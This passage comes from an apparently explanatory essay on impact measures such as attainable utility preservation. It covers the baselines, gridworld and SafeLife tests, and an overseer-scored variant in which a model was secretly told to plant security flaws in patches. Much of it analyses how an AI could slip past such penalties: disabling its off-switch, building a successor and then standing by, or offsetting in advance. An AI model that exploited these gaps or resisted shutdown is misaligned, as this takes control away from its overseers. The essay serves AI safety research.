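| Stepwise inaction | The world if the AI skipped this one action | Leave some delayed effects of its own in place |

The starting-state baseline penalizes an AI when the hands of a clock move. DeepMind Safety Research found that AUP with this baseline interfered in a test called Sushi, where the AI should let a person eat the sushi on a conveyor belt. The inaction baseline solves this, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it encourages offsetting.

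Turner and colleagues link each baseline to an assumption about how the world comes to be the way people want it. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged it that way. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will make it that way. The stepwise baseline lets people keep adjusting to what the AI does.

The stepwise baseline can miss large delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step the AI is still running, and each later step counts for 0.996 times as much as the one before. Running forever is then worth 250 points. The AI has two steps in which to disable its off-switch before someone uses it. In the paper's calculation, it can attain 250 if it disables the switch now and 249 if it waits, because it can still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty is only 1. An inaction rollout corrects this by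 comparing a future in which the AI disables the switch and then idles with one in which it idles throughout. The penalty is then substantial, because the AI is shut off in the second future.

Krakovna describes a more dangerous version of the open front door. An AI driving a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and the car then keeps its speed unless the AI intervenes. There is a red light ahead and a pedestrian on the road. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means hitting the pedestrian, so the measure counts the collision as no impact and braking as a change. A rollout could penalise the AI when it accelerates, but wouldn't give the AI a reason to brake.

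Krakovna sees a trade-off, because a baseline that makes an AI undo its delayed harm may also make it undo the result its owners wanted. She suggests rewarding the AI only while its task remains done, so that it loses reward if it undoes the task, and then using the inaction baseline. If rewards are rare, the designers could restart the inaction baseline from the last situation in which the AI earned one.

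The commenter adamShimi proposed comparing both options with the present state of the world. Turner liked the idea but thought it would make an AI resist shutdown, because the AI is currently on and letting someone switch it off would count as a large loss. Armstrong also objected in the same thread that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time, since an AI may judge a future action differently now from how it will when the time comes. In his 2018 post, Turner gave a proof that his own penalty is consistent, assuming the unit of impact stays fixed.

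None of these baselines goes back to a time before the AI was running.

### Gridworld tests

Turner first tested AUP in 2018 on seven gridworlds. The AI had to reach a goal or save an object without causing some side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner, breaking a vase, running over a dog or disabling its own off-switch. The auxiliary goals were the possible positions of the board. By Turner's account, a version of AUP that used the simulator to plan ahead behaved well. When the dog was in the way, this version waited until near the end of its plan before entering the dog's path. A version that learned by trial and error had trouble with the dog and the off-switch, because it could evaluate the effect of waiting for only one step.

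The tests in *Conservative Agency* used five gridworlds. The agent had at most 20 steps, and at each step it could move in one of four directions or do nothing. It earned 1 point for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the experimenters subtracted 2 points from its final score, but the agent did not see this deduction. By default, the tests used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave random rewards to the states of the grid.

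In Options, the agent must not push a crate irreversibly into a corner. In Damage, it must not bump into a person. In Correction, it must leave an off-switch alone, and in Offset, it must rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back. In Interference, it must let a pallet reach a person. The experimenters compared AUP with versions that lacked one of its features, an ordinary learner with no penalty, and relative reachability, an earlier measure that penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach.

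| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
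| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The agents failed in the ways that the arguments for each feature predict. The agent penalized only for decreases disabled its off-switch, and the one with the inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt. But the table is weak evidence that attainable utility is better than reachability, since Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses the same baseline and absolute values.

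In further runs without planning, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect in Options. The paper takes this as a sign that the ability to achieve one goal is strongly correlated with the ability to achieve others. An agent with λ above 1 never finished its task by reaching the goal square. Reaching it ends the episode, after which nothing is attainable, so the penalty equals the whole scale and the agent's score is 1 − λ, which is negative.

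### A larger and less predictable world

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. They thought AUP would need more research before it could cope with large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks, whose worlds have billions of possible states.

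The agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells. It can move, do nothing, or create or destroy a living cell next to it. It earns rewards for making grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones, and the experimenters measure how much it disturbs green patterns that don't affect its reward.

This time the agent had a single auxiliary goal, which nobody designed. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue that reward, followed by 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty. The formula divided the total change in Q by the number of auxiliary goals instead of by the scale.

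| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Make grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Make grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a goal learned from random wandering, though they vary a lot between tasks. An agent with a simpler penalty, on changes from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in the second and third tasks, where the green patterns stayed still, but it usually earned no reward in the fourth, where the world changed on its own. Most of the tests also used the same eight environments as training, and side effects tended to increase as the number of environments grew. With a large enough λ, the AUP agent stopped moving altogether.

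SafeLife also provides a small example of an impact that comes from being present. Cells next to the agent can't come to life or die, so the agent can disturb a moving pattern by standing beside it. An agent that does nothing still gets no AUP penalty, because the two terms in the formula are equal.

### Overseers in place of attainable utilities

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026), William Overman and Mohsen Bayati apply the idea to language models. They replace Q with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller language models, and use the penalty

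Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

Here q_i is the score that overseer i gives to an action, and a₀ is a cautious action used as the baseline. The agent chooses the action with the highest utility minus λ times Δ. In the main coding test, which had a target harm rate of 5 per cent, λ rose by 0.285 after a harmful choice and fell by 0.015 after a harmless one, so it took nineteen harmless choices to offset one harmful choice.

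For this test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. The experimenters secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch about half the time. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each patch, and the least thorough patch served as a₀. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29 per cent of the problems but let flaws through in 55 per cent of cases. With the 5 per cent target, flaws got through in 5.0 per cent of cases, but the system solved only 14.3 per cent of the problems, about half as many. Always choosing the least thorough patch would have solved 12 per cent and let no flaws through.

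It did better in text adventures that record ethical violations. In *Pendragon Rising*, a 10 per cent target reduced violations from 30 per cent to 8.2 per cent and kept 76 per cent of the reward.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP. An agent crossed a grid with eight species, which were numerous in summer and sparse in winter. In this test, the overseers' scores were true attainable utilities. The agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with a fixed weight, with almost the same rate of harmful steps (22.9 and 22.5 per cent, respectively). That rate also varied much less between runs with the adjustable weight.

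With general scores, though, the penalty may no longer measure power. The overseers in the coding test looked for suspicious or unusual code, so a patch that gave someone control of other systems would stand out in their scores only if they noticed that effect. The absolute values also no longer serve their original purpose. A patch that every overseer rates as cleaner than the cautious one gets the same penalty as a patch they rate as dirtier by the same amount.

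The agent could not build another agent in any of these experiments. The gridworld agents could only move around and touch things, the SafeLife agent could create cells that follow fixed rules, and the language models wrote patches or chose from a menu of actions. The experiments therefore provide no evidence for or against Turner's claim that AUP would penalize an agent about as much for creating a powerful successor as for becoming powerful itself.

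## An AI that builds another machine and then stands by

AUP penalizes an AI's actions one at a time, and the penalty for doing nothing is always zero. An AI that builds a machine to do a job and then leaves it running takes far fewer actions that can be penalized than one that does the job itself.

The best-known example comes from the comments on Turner's 2018 post. A commenter objected that an AI driving on a motorway can't safely stop acting halfway, although competent driving is not a high-impact plan. Turner accepted the point and answered that an AI told to work as a chauffeur could build a self-driving car that needed only one action to start.

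### The chauffeur's car

Suppose the AI is driving and the road to the passenger's destination has forty bends. At the first bend, AUP compares turning the wheel with leaving it alone. An inaction rollout assumes the AI does nothing after that choice, so in the forecasts the car leaves the road at the second bend if the AI turns and at the first if it doesn't. That difference counts as an impact, and the AI can incur another penalty at every later bend. Krakovna regards this "winding road" problem as a general fault of inaction rollouts.

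The self-driving car avoids the problem because the AI never touches the wheel.

| What the AI does | Alternative | What the penalty covers |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the car | Leaves the parts in the garage | What the AI could achieve with a car |
| Starts the car | Leaves it parked | What the AI could achieve as a result of the journey |
| Stands by for the rest of the journey | Stands by | Nothing, because the two are the same |

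The AI gets no penalty while it stands by, whatever the car does. If the car drives into a shop window twenty minutes later, the AI's action is still the same as the baseline it is compared with, which is doing nothing. It could only have incurred a penalty for the crash when it built or started the car, and only if it foresaw the crash.

Krakovna describes building a successor as a switch from the stepwise baseline to the inaction baseline. Once the AI has started the car, it takes no further action, so the only comparison left is with a world where it never started the car. A commenter in the 2018 thread noticed the drawback that people's reactions to the car then count as part of the AI's impact. If the neighbours see the car and order their own, their orders follow from the AI's one action. The AI therefore has a reason to discourage such reactions.

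Turner proposed an extra rule called intent verification. In its simplest form, it penalises any action that doesn't make the AI's task more attainable than doing nothing would. He thought the self-driving car should pass a weak version of this test, which is right, since a car helps to deliver a passenger. But a much more powerful machine would also pass if it helped with the task, so only the ordinary AUP penalty could prevent the AI from building one.

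The commenter who had raised the motorway example concluded more generally from Turner's answer that an AI might create a successor to carry out a low-impact plan and then do nothing itself. In the commenter's view, the successor would be harder to interrupt than the original AI. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists a similar concern among its open questions, because the AI's operations don't necessarily stop when the AI does.

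Turner argues that AUP is shutdown-safe because switching an AI off affects the outside world in much the same way as leaving it idle, and the penalty already covers a future in which the AI acts and then idles. The comparison holds for the chauffeur, because the car drives on whether its builder is idle or off. But switching off *the car* on a motorway could kill its passenger, and the builder's score does not cover that possibility.

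### Is creating a successor as impactful as being one?

Turner wanted an impact measure to penalise an AI equally for having a large impact and for creating a successor that has one. He thought AUP did this because it does not depend on who is to blame, so creating a high-impact successor is "basically just as impactful as being that successor agent".

Suppose that if an AI did nothing, it could attain 0.2 on Turner's scale from 0 to 1 for each of its auxiliary goals. It could instead make itself more capable, build a capable successor that obeys it, or build one that takes its resources.

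| Action | Attainable utility after doing nothing | Attainable utility after acting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become more capable | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Build an obedient successor | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Build a successor that takes its resources | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Turner's claim holds for the obedient successor. The AI can achieve as much by giving it orders as by having its abilities, so the change is 0.6 either way. Building the disobedient successor also has a measured impact, but only a third as large, even if that successor is just as capable and much more dangerous.

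The scores differ because they depend on the builder's options, not on what the successor does. An obedient successor that never receives an order scores 0.6. One that robs its builder and then everyone else scores 0.2, because its builder had only 0.2 to lose. If the builder had started with 0.02, the same robbery would have scored 0.02.

This may not matter if the impact allowance is small. With the allowance of 0.002 from the earlier paperclip example, the penalty would be 300 points for building the obedient successor and 100 for building the disobedient one. The AI can earn at most 1 point from the task, so it would build neither.

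It matters more in the shorter 2019 formula, which divides the change by what the AI could attain after doing nothing. The ratio is 3 for the obedient successor and 1 for the disobedient one, so with a λ of 0.67 their penalties are 2.01 and 0.67. If building either took a single step and earned 1 point of task reward, the AI would build only the disobedient successor, which takes away what the AI could attain. The penalty for a loss of attainable utility can't exceed λ in this formula, because the AI can't lose more than it could have attained after doing nothing.

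Armstrong argued in 2020 that building a powerful second system can leave the builder's impact score unchanged.

AUP does better at distinguishing narrow machines from general ones. When critics complained that AUP would stop an AI from doing useful work because of the risk to itself, Turner replied that the AI could build a "narrow subagent" to do the work. Building one should incur a small penalty. Suppose there are 30 auxiliary goals with equal weight, and a self-driving car raises two of them from 0.2 to 0.3. The average change is then about 0.0067, compared with 0.6 for an obedient successor that helps with everything.

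With the same paperclip unit, the AI would be willing to build the car once its budget exceeded about 67 units. It would need more than 2,000 units to build the successor that robs it and more than 6,000 to build the obedient one. Designers who raised the budget gradually, as Turner recommends, would get a working chauffeur long before they allowed anything worse. The general idea behind AUP works well in this example, even though AUP ranks the two powerful successors in the wrong order.

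### Counting what the successor goes on to do

Krakovna replied to Armstrong that an AI does not avoid a penalty by creating a successor. An inaction rollout forecasts what happens if the builder does nothing while the successor works, so the penalty for creating the successor reflects the successor's later impact.

Suppose the disobedient successor does nothing on its first day, then takes its builder's resources over the following year. A comparison on the first day might show no change in what the builder could attain. But a year-long rollout shows the fall from 0.2 to 0, so the builder incurs the penalty when it switches the successor on.

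Armstrong replied that rollouts did not seem to solve the problem he had described. Krakovna suspected that the stepwise baseline was at least partly responsible for the problem. She expected AUP to avoid it if AUP used the inaction baseline, and Armstrong's own measure to have it if that measure used the stepwise baseline.

Even a perfect forecast leaves out harm that doesn't affect the builder's own options, such as the loss to people who liked a forest the successor cut down.

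Armstrong and Levinstein's list of measurements has the opposite weakness. Armstrong notes that an AI could build a second system inside its box without penalty, because nothing on the list would change. If the second system then changed anything on the list, that change would count as if the first AI had made it.

Suppose the builder gives its successor an impact penalty of its own. A rollout predicts that the successor will do very little, so the successor's conduct adds little to the builder's score. As with the laboratory's staff, the successor's unused capacity counts in full only if the builder can remove the penalty. If the builder can, its attainable utility still rises to 0.8, and building the restrained successor has the same impact as building an unrestrained one.

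If the builder can't remove the restraint on the new machine, the builder's attainable utility might rise only from 0.2 to 0.21. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) then counts building a very capable machine as a low-impact act, even if someone else could remove the restraint in an afternoon.

This verdict is coherent, and it is better than scoring only the forecast, because the builder can't get a low score just by predicting that it will leave the restraint in place. But the verdict covers only the builder's own access to the machine.

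### Penalising an AI for getting better at its own task

A clever AI might become much better at its own task without changing how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals used in the examples so far. In his 2018 post, Turner briefly suggested using the AI's own goal as the only auxiliary goal. In a later review of the post, he asked what would happen if an agent maximised a utility function while penalising itself for becoming more able to maximise it.

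Turner developed this into a new formula in 2020. He argued that an AI seeks power in order to achieve its own goal, so a penalty on becoming better able to achieve that goal should remove the reason to seek power. Let V(s) be the most task reward the AI could collect from situation s onward. Let Q(s, ∅) be the most it could collect if it did nothing for one step and then acted as well as possible. The penalty for action a is

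λ × max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

V(after a) and V(after ∅) are the AI's expected values for the situations that follow the action and the pause. They leave out the reward the AI earns during the step, so it can earn any amount then without penalty, as long as this doesn't increase the reward it expects to earn later. The penalty applies only to increases because Turner did not want to discourage cautious plans that leave the AI less able to earn reward than it might have been.

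He changed the divisor because the old one made the penalty smaller as an AI grew more powerful. The new divisor is the amount the AI loses by wasting one step. If that amount is zero, doing nothing is already the best action, so the AI does nothing.

Suppose an AI has ten days to make paperclips and a machine that makes ten a day. It also has the parts for a second machine with the same output, which it could spend a day assembling instead of making paperclips.

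If the AI assembles the machine today, it can make 20 paperclips a day for nine days, or 180. If it idles today, its best plan is to assemble the machine tomorrow and make 160. Idling today therefore loses 20 paperclips, which is the divisor in the penalty. Building the machine today also raises what the AI can make from tomorrow onward by 20, so the penalty is λ × 20/20, or λ. Making 10 paperclips today has no penalty, because tomorrow the AI will be in the same position as if it had idled.

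An AI that never builds the second machine makes 100 paperclips without a penalty. One that builds it immediately scores 180 − λ, so the designers must set λ above 80 to stop it.

If the parts were for a machine that made 1,000 paperclips a day, the penalty for building it would still be λ. The AI could make 9,090 paperclips if it built the machine immediately, or 8,080 if it idled for a day first, so the gain and the divisor would both be 1,010. The penalty therefore depends on how the successor compares with the AI's best available plan, not on how powerful the successor is. The designers would now need a λ above 8,990.

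If the AI has the parts for both machines, the penalty is still λ for building the large one but about 0.08λ for the small one. Turner hoped for a gap of this size, arguing that if the penalty for catastrophic plans were, say, ten times that for any reasonable plan, designers could start with a large λ and lower it slowly until the AI became useful. But in this example the large machine also earns far more reward, so a λ high enough to stop the AI from building it would also stop the AI from building the small one.

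### The upper bound and its limits

Turner's main argument for the formula is that the penalty can only reduce the AI's reward. The most it can earn with the penalty is therefore never more than the most it could earn without it:

V_AUP(s) ≤ V(s)

If designers can keep V from rising much, they also limit V_AUP, which measures how well the AI can achieve the penalised goal it actually pursues. They don't have to guess which auxiliary goals to include, because they wrote the task reward. An AI that built a successor to help with its task would become better at earning the task reward, and the formula penalises that improvement.

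This sets a ceiling on V_AUP but does not fix its value. In the paperclip example with two ordinary machines and a λ of 200, the AI could earn 180 without the penalty but only 100 with it, so it could gain up to 80 points of penalised reward without any increase in V. Turner noted this possibility but did not think it was serious. He also acknowledged that Armstrong's objection about a second system still applied after the changes, though he did not believe it would be insurmountable.

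The argument also assumes that the task reward is the AI's goal. Turner has since added a note to the work calling this a misconception, because in many AI systems the reward adjusts the system during training and does not specify its goal. If a trained AI has a different goal, limiting its ability to earn the task reward may not limit its ability to achieve that goal.

The new formula performs worse than the old one on the successor that robs its builder. The old formula at least counted the fall from 0.2 to 0, whereas the new one penalises only increases. Turner could reply that an AI would have no reason to build a machine that makes it worse at its task, but the AI might build one by mistake.

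### Between doing nothing and optimising fully

Krakovna objected strongly to the proposal. She thought that an AI whose task reward was set against a penalty on the same reward would either do nothing or optimise the task as though there were no penalty, depending on λ.

The paperclip AI has a third option, since it can make 10 paperclips a day without improving its position. But many tasks give no reward until they are finished. Suppose an AI earns 1 point for putting a strawberry on a plate. This takes three steps, and each step of delay reduces the value of the reward by a tenth.

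The first two steps earn nothing and bring the AI closer to the plate, so each has a penalty of about 1.11λ. The last step has no penalty. Counting the delays, the whole job is worth

0.81 − 2.11λ

The AI therefore puts the strawberry on the plate as quickly as it can if λ is below about 0.38, and does nothing if λ is higher. Krakovna proposed a test with three behaviours: putting a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, doing so while taking over the world, and doing nothing. She wanted to check that the AI could choose the first behaviour and not only switch between the other two as λ changed.

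Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether the idea made sense before anyone had written an equation for it. He argued that optimising for something over time means putting yourself in a better position to get it, so ruling that out would leave only actions that bring immediate results. Turner replied with the example of a factory manager who is told to make a lot of paperclips this month but will be fired for increasing production capacity. The manager could still plan ahead and prevent problems without expanding the factory.

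Turner then compared three plans for an AI. In the first, it makes 10 paperclips a day. In the second, it also takes over the planet and controls a conglomerate able to make millions, but still makes only 10 a day. In the third, it takes over the planet and makes the millions. The first two plans would score the same on a measure of paperclip output. Turner wanted his measure to count the takeover in the second plan as a gain in power, even though the AI never uses that power.

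Shah understood the instruction only because it named the forbidden improvements. He asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours or reduce defects by buying steel from a different supplier. He also asked what it would mean to optimise for curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions but did not answer them in the thread.

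### Harm without a gain in power

Krakovna's other main objection was that the new formula ignores side effects. If an AI smashes every vase in a house on its way to the kitchen, the damage doesn't improve its ability to earn the task reward, so the formula doesn't penalize it. The earlier versions with random auxiliary goals could discourage such damage, and their good results in SafeLife don't apply to the new one. Turner agreed that the new version would do badly in SafeLife, but he argued that SafeLife was the wrong test because its agent has nobody to gain power over.

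He was relying on what he calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that when an AI's goal differs from what people want, the best plan for achieving the goal tends to be catastrophic *because* it involves seeking power. If so, an AI with no incentive to seek power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe.

Krakovna was not convinced, because pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could all be catastrophic without anyone taking over the world. She imagined an AI that accidentally lets a virus escape while doing virus research. The formula would penalise the AI for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but not for causing the pandemic.

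There is little experimental evidence. In the gridworld with an off-switch, the earlier version without planning disabled the switch when λ was 1 or less, while the new version did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. Krakovna said that a single gridworld was far from sufficient. Turner later accepted that critics had given good arguments against his equations, but he still thought there might be a better way to express the idea.

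### Scoring the successor by its own capacity

Turner said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that his idea was for an agent to preserve *its* ability to do a range of things. The AI can calculate its own ability because its designers have given it a list of possible actions and a stream of observations. Nobody has provided either for the machines it might build.

A measure that scored a successor by the successor's own capacity would have to calculate attainable utility from the successor's position. In the earlier example, it would give 0.8 to both the obedient successor and the one that robs its builder, because they are equally capable. To calculate this, the AI would need to find the successor in its model of the world, work out which actions the successor could take, and estimate how well those actions could achieve each goal.

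Finding the successor is difficult because machines don't have obvious boundaries. With the self-driving car, the successor could be the software, the vehicle that runs it or a fleet of ten thousand vehicles under one server. The software can achieve almost nothing without a vehicle, while the fleet can achieve far more than any one car. A successor may also appear gradually. If an AI adds one component a day to an ordinary factory until the factory can run itself, there may be no single day when it created an agent.

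A commenter on Turner's 2018 post asked the related question of how AUP would handle an AI that copied itself, especially if the copies had no off-switch. Once the original is switched off, its attainable utility is zero even if a thousand copies are still running, unless the designers count the copies as the same agent.

Krakovna argued that an impact measure needs to identify only the situation before the successor existed, not the successor itself. This works for scoring what the successor does, because the AI can compare the later world with the earlier one without knowing which machine caused the difference. The comparison doesn't show what the successor could do but hasn't done.

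Even if the AI could find the successor, it would have to decide which actions count as available to the successor. If these include anything the successor's hardware could do with different software, an ordinary laptop counts as being as capable as the best program that would fit on it, and delivering laptops to an office might be a high-impact act. If they include only what the existing software allows, a machine with a built-in impact penalty counts as unable to do whatever the penalty prevents, so building it once again scores as low-impact.

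## A new species created and then told to stay on its planet

A builder can also add the restraint after the powerful thing exists. In the comments on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the commenter who raised the motorway example described someone who wants an intelligent species to live on a single new planet. If she creates the species and then does nothing, it will spread to a great many planets and cause havoc, but a "stern chat" soon after creation will convince its members that staying home is a good idea. The commenter thought she should create the species and have the chat, because some safe plans have unsafe beginnings.

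Later in the exchange, the commenter compared this to building "a rather powerful AI system that is transparent and able to be monitored". Such a system might need constant supervision, but that wouldn't be much of a burden. The species example is therefore the closest in the literature to building a powerful AI and then restraining it.

### Net change and total change

Suppose an AI has the task of creating the species. If it left the planet empty, it could attain an average of 0.70 for its auxiliary goals. If it creates the species and then idles, the species uses up most of what any other goal would need, and the average falls to 0.10. If it tells the species in time to stay on its planet, the average recovers to 0.68.

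The plan lowers average attainable utility from 0.70 to 0.68, so its impact is 0.02 when scored as a whole. Under Turner's stepwise method, creating the species has an impact of 0.60, because it lowers the average to 0.10 when idling would have kept it at 0.70. Telling the species to stay on its planet has an impact of 0.58, because it raises the average to 0.68 when idling would have left it at 0.10. The total is 1.18, because the stepwise method adds the two changes even though they nearly cancel.

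If the budget is 0.10, this difference determines what the AI does. The penalty for using the whole budget is 1 point, which is also the most the AI can earn from the task. The penalty for the plan is 0.2 points if the AI scores it as a whole, so the AI goes ahead, but 11.8 points if the AI scores it by steps, so the planet stays empty.

The figure of 0.60 depends on an inaction rollout. Without one, the AUP calculation would allow the AI to give the talk at the next step, which is how the AI would begin to pursue almost any other goal. The AI's attainable utility after creating the species would then be about 0.68, and creation would have an impact of only 0.02. The measure would treat a restraint that the AI could still apply as one it was certain to apply.

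Turner's AI also plans over a fixed period, such as a hundred years, and its forecast of what happens if it idles stops when that period ends. An AI that created the species in the final year could get a low score because the forecast would end before the species had spread. Turner lists this as a possible flaw. He suggests that people could commit to shutting down any AI that does nothing for a long time and then starts acting again, but he asks how far anyone can trust this solution.

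### Why Turner counts every step

Turner proved that an AI can't reduce a plan's total penalty by adding another action. Each action's penalty is a sum of absolute values, which can't be negative, so another action either raises the total or leaves it unchanged. Once the AI has created the species, no later action can reduce the 0.60 penalty.

He wanted this result because offsetting can be harmful. Daniel Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* (2019) describes an AI that paints a car pink. The owner notices and posts about it online, which changes many computers and many people's memories. If the AI scores its whole plan by how far the resulting world is from one in which it was never active, it gets a better score by tricking the owner into thinking the car is still its old colour. The trick and the stern chat both bring the world closer to how it would have been, so we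 can't tell them apart by the score alone.

Turner asked how a measure could decide which effects to offset without making a value judgement. The commenter didn't know, and said that while writing the reply they had grown more pessimistic about finding any sensible impact measure.

Turner's other reason is shutdown safety. Suppose someone switches the AI off after it has created the species but before it has given the talk. The species spreads, and attainable utility stays at 0.10. The whole-plan score of 0.02 gave no warning of this. People are most likely to switch off an AI when something has gone wrong, and they can't do so safely if its plans are harmless only when complete. Turner asked whether juggling bombs should count as low-impact just because the juggler is good. (He has since said that he no longer endorses grading impact measures by the list of requirements that this one comes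 from.)

One could instead add the chance of an interruption to the whole-plan score. If there is a probability p that the talk never happens, the expected impact is

0.02(1 − p) + 0.60p = 0.02 + 0.58p

With a 5 per cent chance, this is 0.049, less than half the budget. The AI would go ahead unless p exceeded about 13.8 per cent, so it would accept a one-in-eight chance of losing most of what it could attain for its other goals. This happens because averaging treats a small chance of disaster the same as a certain but minor loss.

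The result is different if the restraint needs regular upkeep. Suppose someone has to repeat the talk every year, there is a 5 per cent chance each year that nobody does, and a single lapse lets the species escape. The chance of at least one lapse is about 14.3 per cent after three years, which raises the expected impact to 0.103. An impact budget of 0.10 would therefore allow a plan that needed two years of supervision but not one that needed three.

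But shutdown safety doesn't justify the full score of 1.18. The worst moment to interrupt the plan is just after the AI has created the species, when the loss is 0.60. A measure could score the plan at 0.60 and guard just as well against the risk of starting it. Only the ban on offsetting can justify the other 0.58, which is a penalty for making things safe again.

### A budget that permits creation without the talk

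Turner first replied that the AI could design a species that wouldn't want to spread. The commenter answered that this might not be possible, and that a good measure should work in worlds where it isn't, then added that the species had to be more or less human and that nobody could program its DNA in advance. Turner said that in that case people probably shouldn't create it, because creating beings with even slightly different morals is morally risky.

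His more general argument relies on raising the budget slowly. If no low-impact plan can achieve a goal, the first plan to fit within the budget should be the one with the least impact, without any unnecessary side effects. This fails in the species example, because creating the species and staying silent has a stepwise impact of 0.60, while creating it and giving the talk has an impact of 1.18. If the AI earns its reward just for creating the species, designers who raise the budget will first get a plan that creates the species and omits the talk.

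Turner had anticipated the general problem, noting that his argument assumes the impact measure permits no undesirable "pseudo-ways" of reaching the goal before it permits the intended one. He thought this was plausible but said that people shouldn't take it for granted. The designers could reward the AI only if the species stays on its planet, but then they have to foresee the danger and write it into the task, and an impact measure was meant to make that unnecessary.

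Turner concedes that low-impact plans that begin with a high-impact step seem to need "some contortion". *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* goes further and argues that a method must allow some high-impact side effects, because they may sometimes be necessary, especially where several agents share a world. None of the three leading methods it examines meets all its requirements.

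### When the dangerous step is already behind

An AI may also be halfway through such a plan. Filan describes a case, credited to Adam Gleave, in which an AI has built most of a nuclear power plant but not its safety features. The plant will soon start running, and it will release dangerous radiation if the AI does no more work. The AI should add the safety features, but a measure with a stepwise baseline penalises it for doing so.

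The commenter on Turner's post used a similar example to complain that AUP depends too much on the order of building. Suppose that a bare reactor reduces attainable utility by 0.40 and that the containment building restores 0.38. An AI that builds the reactor first has a total impact of 0.78. If it builds the containment first, each step might have an impact of only 0.01, for a total of 0.02, even though the finished plant is the same.

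The commenter called this difference "whacky and dangerous". The difference is sensible when the AI is choosing how to begin, because only one of these plans would leave a bare reactor if someone switched off the builder. But once the bare reactor exists, the difference becomes dangerous because it gives the AI a reason to leave the reactor bare.

The table applies three ways of scoring to the species, both before the AI begins and after it has created the species.

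| What the AI compares | Create and talk | Create and stay silent | Talk, once the species exists | Stay silent, once the species exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole plan with never starting | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| The rest of the plan with idling from now on | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Each step with idling at that step | 1.18 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0 |

With a budget of 0.10, an AI that compares the whole plan with never starting creates the species and tells it to stay on its planet. An AI that scores each step never creates the species. An AI that keeps recalculating the impact of the rest of its plan produces the worst result. It creates the species because the complete plan scores 0.02, then stays silent because the talk would have an impact of 0.58. Turner rejected penalising only the overall difference a whole plan makes for this reason, noting that such versions of AUP are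 not consistent over time.

Stepwise scoring avoids that problem only if the AI knows in advance what the species will do. Suppose the AI expects the species to stay at home and creates it at an impact of 0.02, then learns a year later that the species is about to leave. Telling the species to stay now has an impact of 0.58, nearly six times the budget, so the AI does nothing. An extra rule in Turner's design makes this worse. To stop an AI from repeating a harmful action that keeps failing, he counts its past penalties against every new plan except doing nothing.

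Turner thought the AI should do nothing in this situation, and that people should switch it off and do the offsetting themselves. If the AI's model of the world was wrong enough for it to cause the problem, the model is probably still wrong, and a second intervention may do more harm. The commenter replied that people might take a while to notice, and that even an AI with an accurate model could cause a mishap if a result it had correctly judged unlikely happened anyway. An earthquake could disrupt the engineers who were supposed to supervise the AI. AUP would then preserve the error, whereas a measure with an earlier baseline would encourage the AI to correct it.

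They had different ideas of what an impact measure is for. The commenter wanted AI to keep the world within the narrow range of conditions in which people thrive, and so thought impact should mean departure from normality. Turner wanted the measure to limit what the AI does, not to make the AI enforce anything on the world.

Once a powerful system exists, the commenter has the better argument about restraining it. Turner's answer works if people can restrain the system themselves. But its builders may be relying on another AI to help, and that AI would need a budget of at least 0.58. That budget would also allow other actions almost as disruptive as creating the species. The commenter made the same point about natural disasters, arguing that a budget large enough to let an AI warn people about a disaster would also let it cause one. Turner replied that an AI rewarded for preventing disasters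 would have nothing to gain by causing them, but that is true only if the designers specified the reward correctly.

### Restraint added before activation

If the AI can alter the species' DNA so that its members never want to leave, it can create the species in one step, with an impact of 0.02. The score is the same if the AI instead sets a recording to play the next morning, telling them to stay. The recording will play even if the AI then does nothing, so the forecast includes it.

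Turner calls this *ex ante* offsetting because the AI sets up the cancellation beforehand. He lists it among the tricks that could defeat AUP, and he designed intent verification to catch it by penalising any action that doesn't help with the task. The recording would pass if the task was to create a species that lives on one planet. It would also pass if the AI could create the species and start the recorder in a single action, since that action as a whole would help. Turner therefore wanted to divide plans into very small actions.

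The recording makes the plan shutdown-safe, because it plays whether or not the AI is still on. But if the recording has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the expected impact is 0.049, the same as when the AI had a 5 per cent chance of never giving the talk. Stepwise scoring would now allow the plan, although the chance of disaster hasn't changed. The method protects against someone switching off the AI at a bad moment, but not against a restraint that doesn't work.

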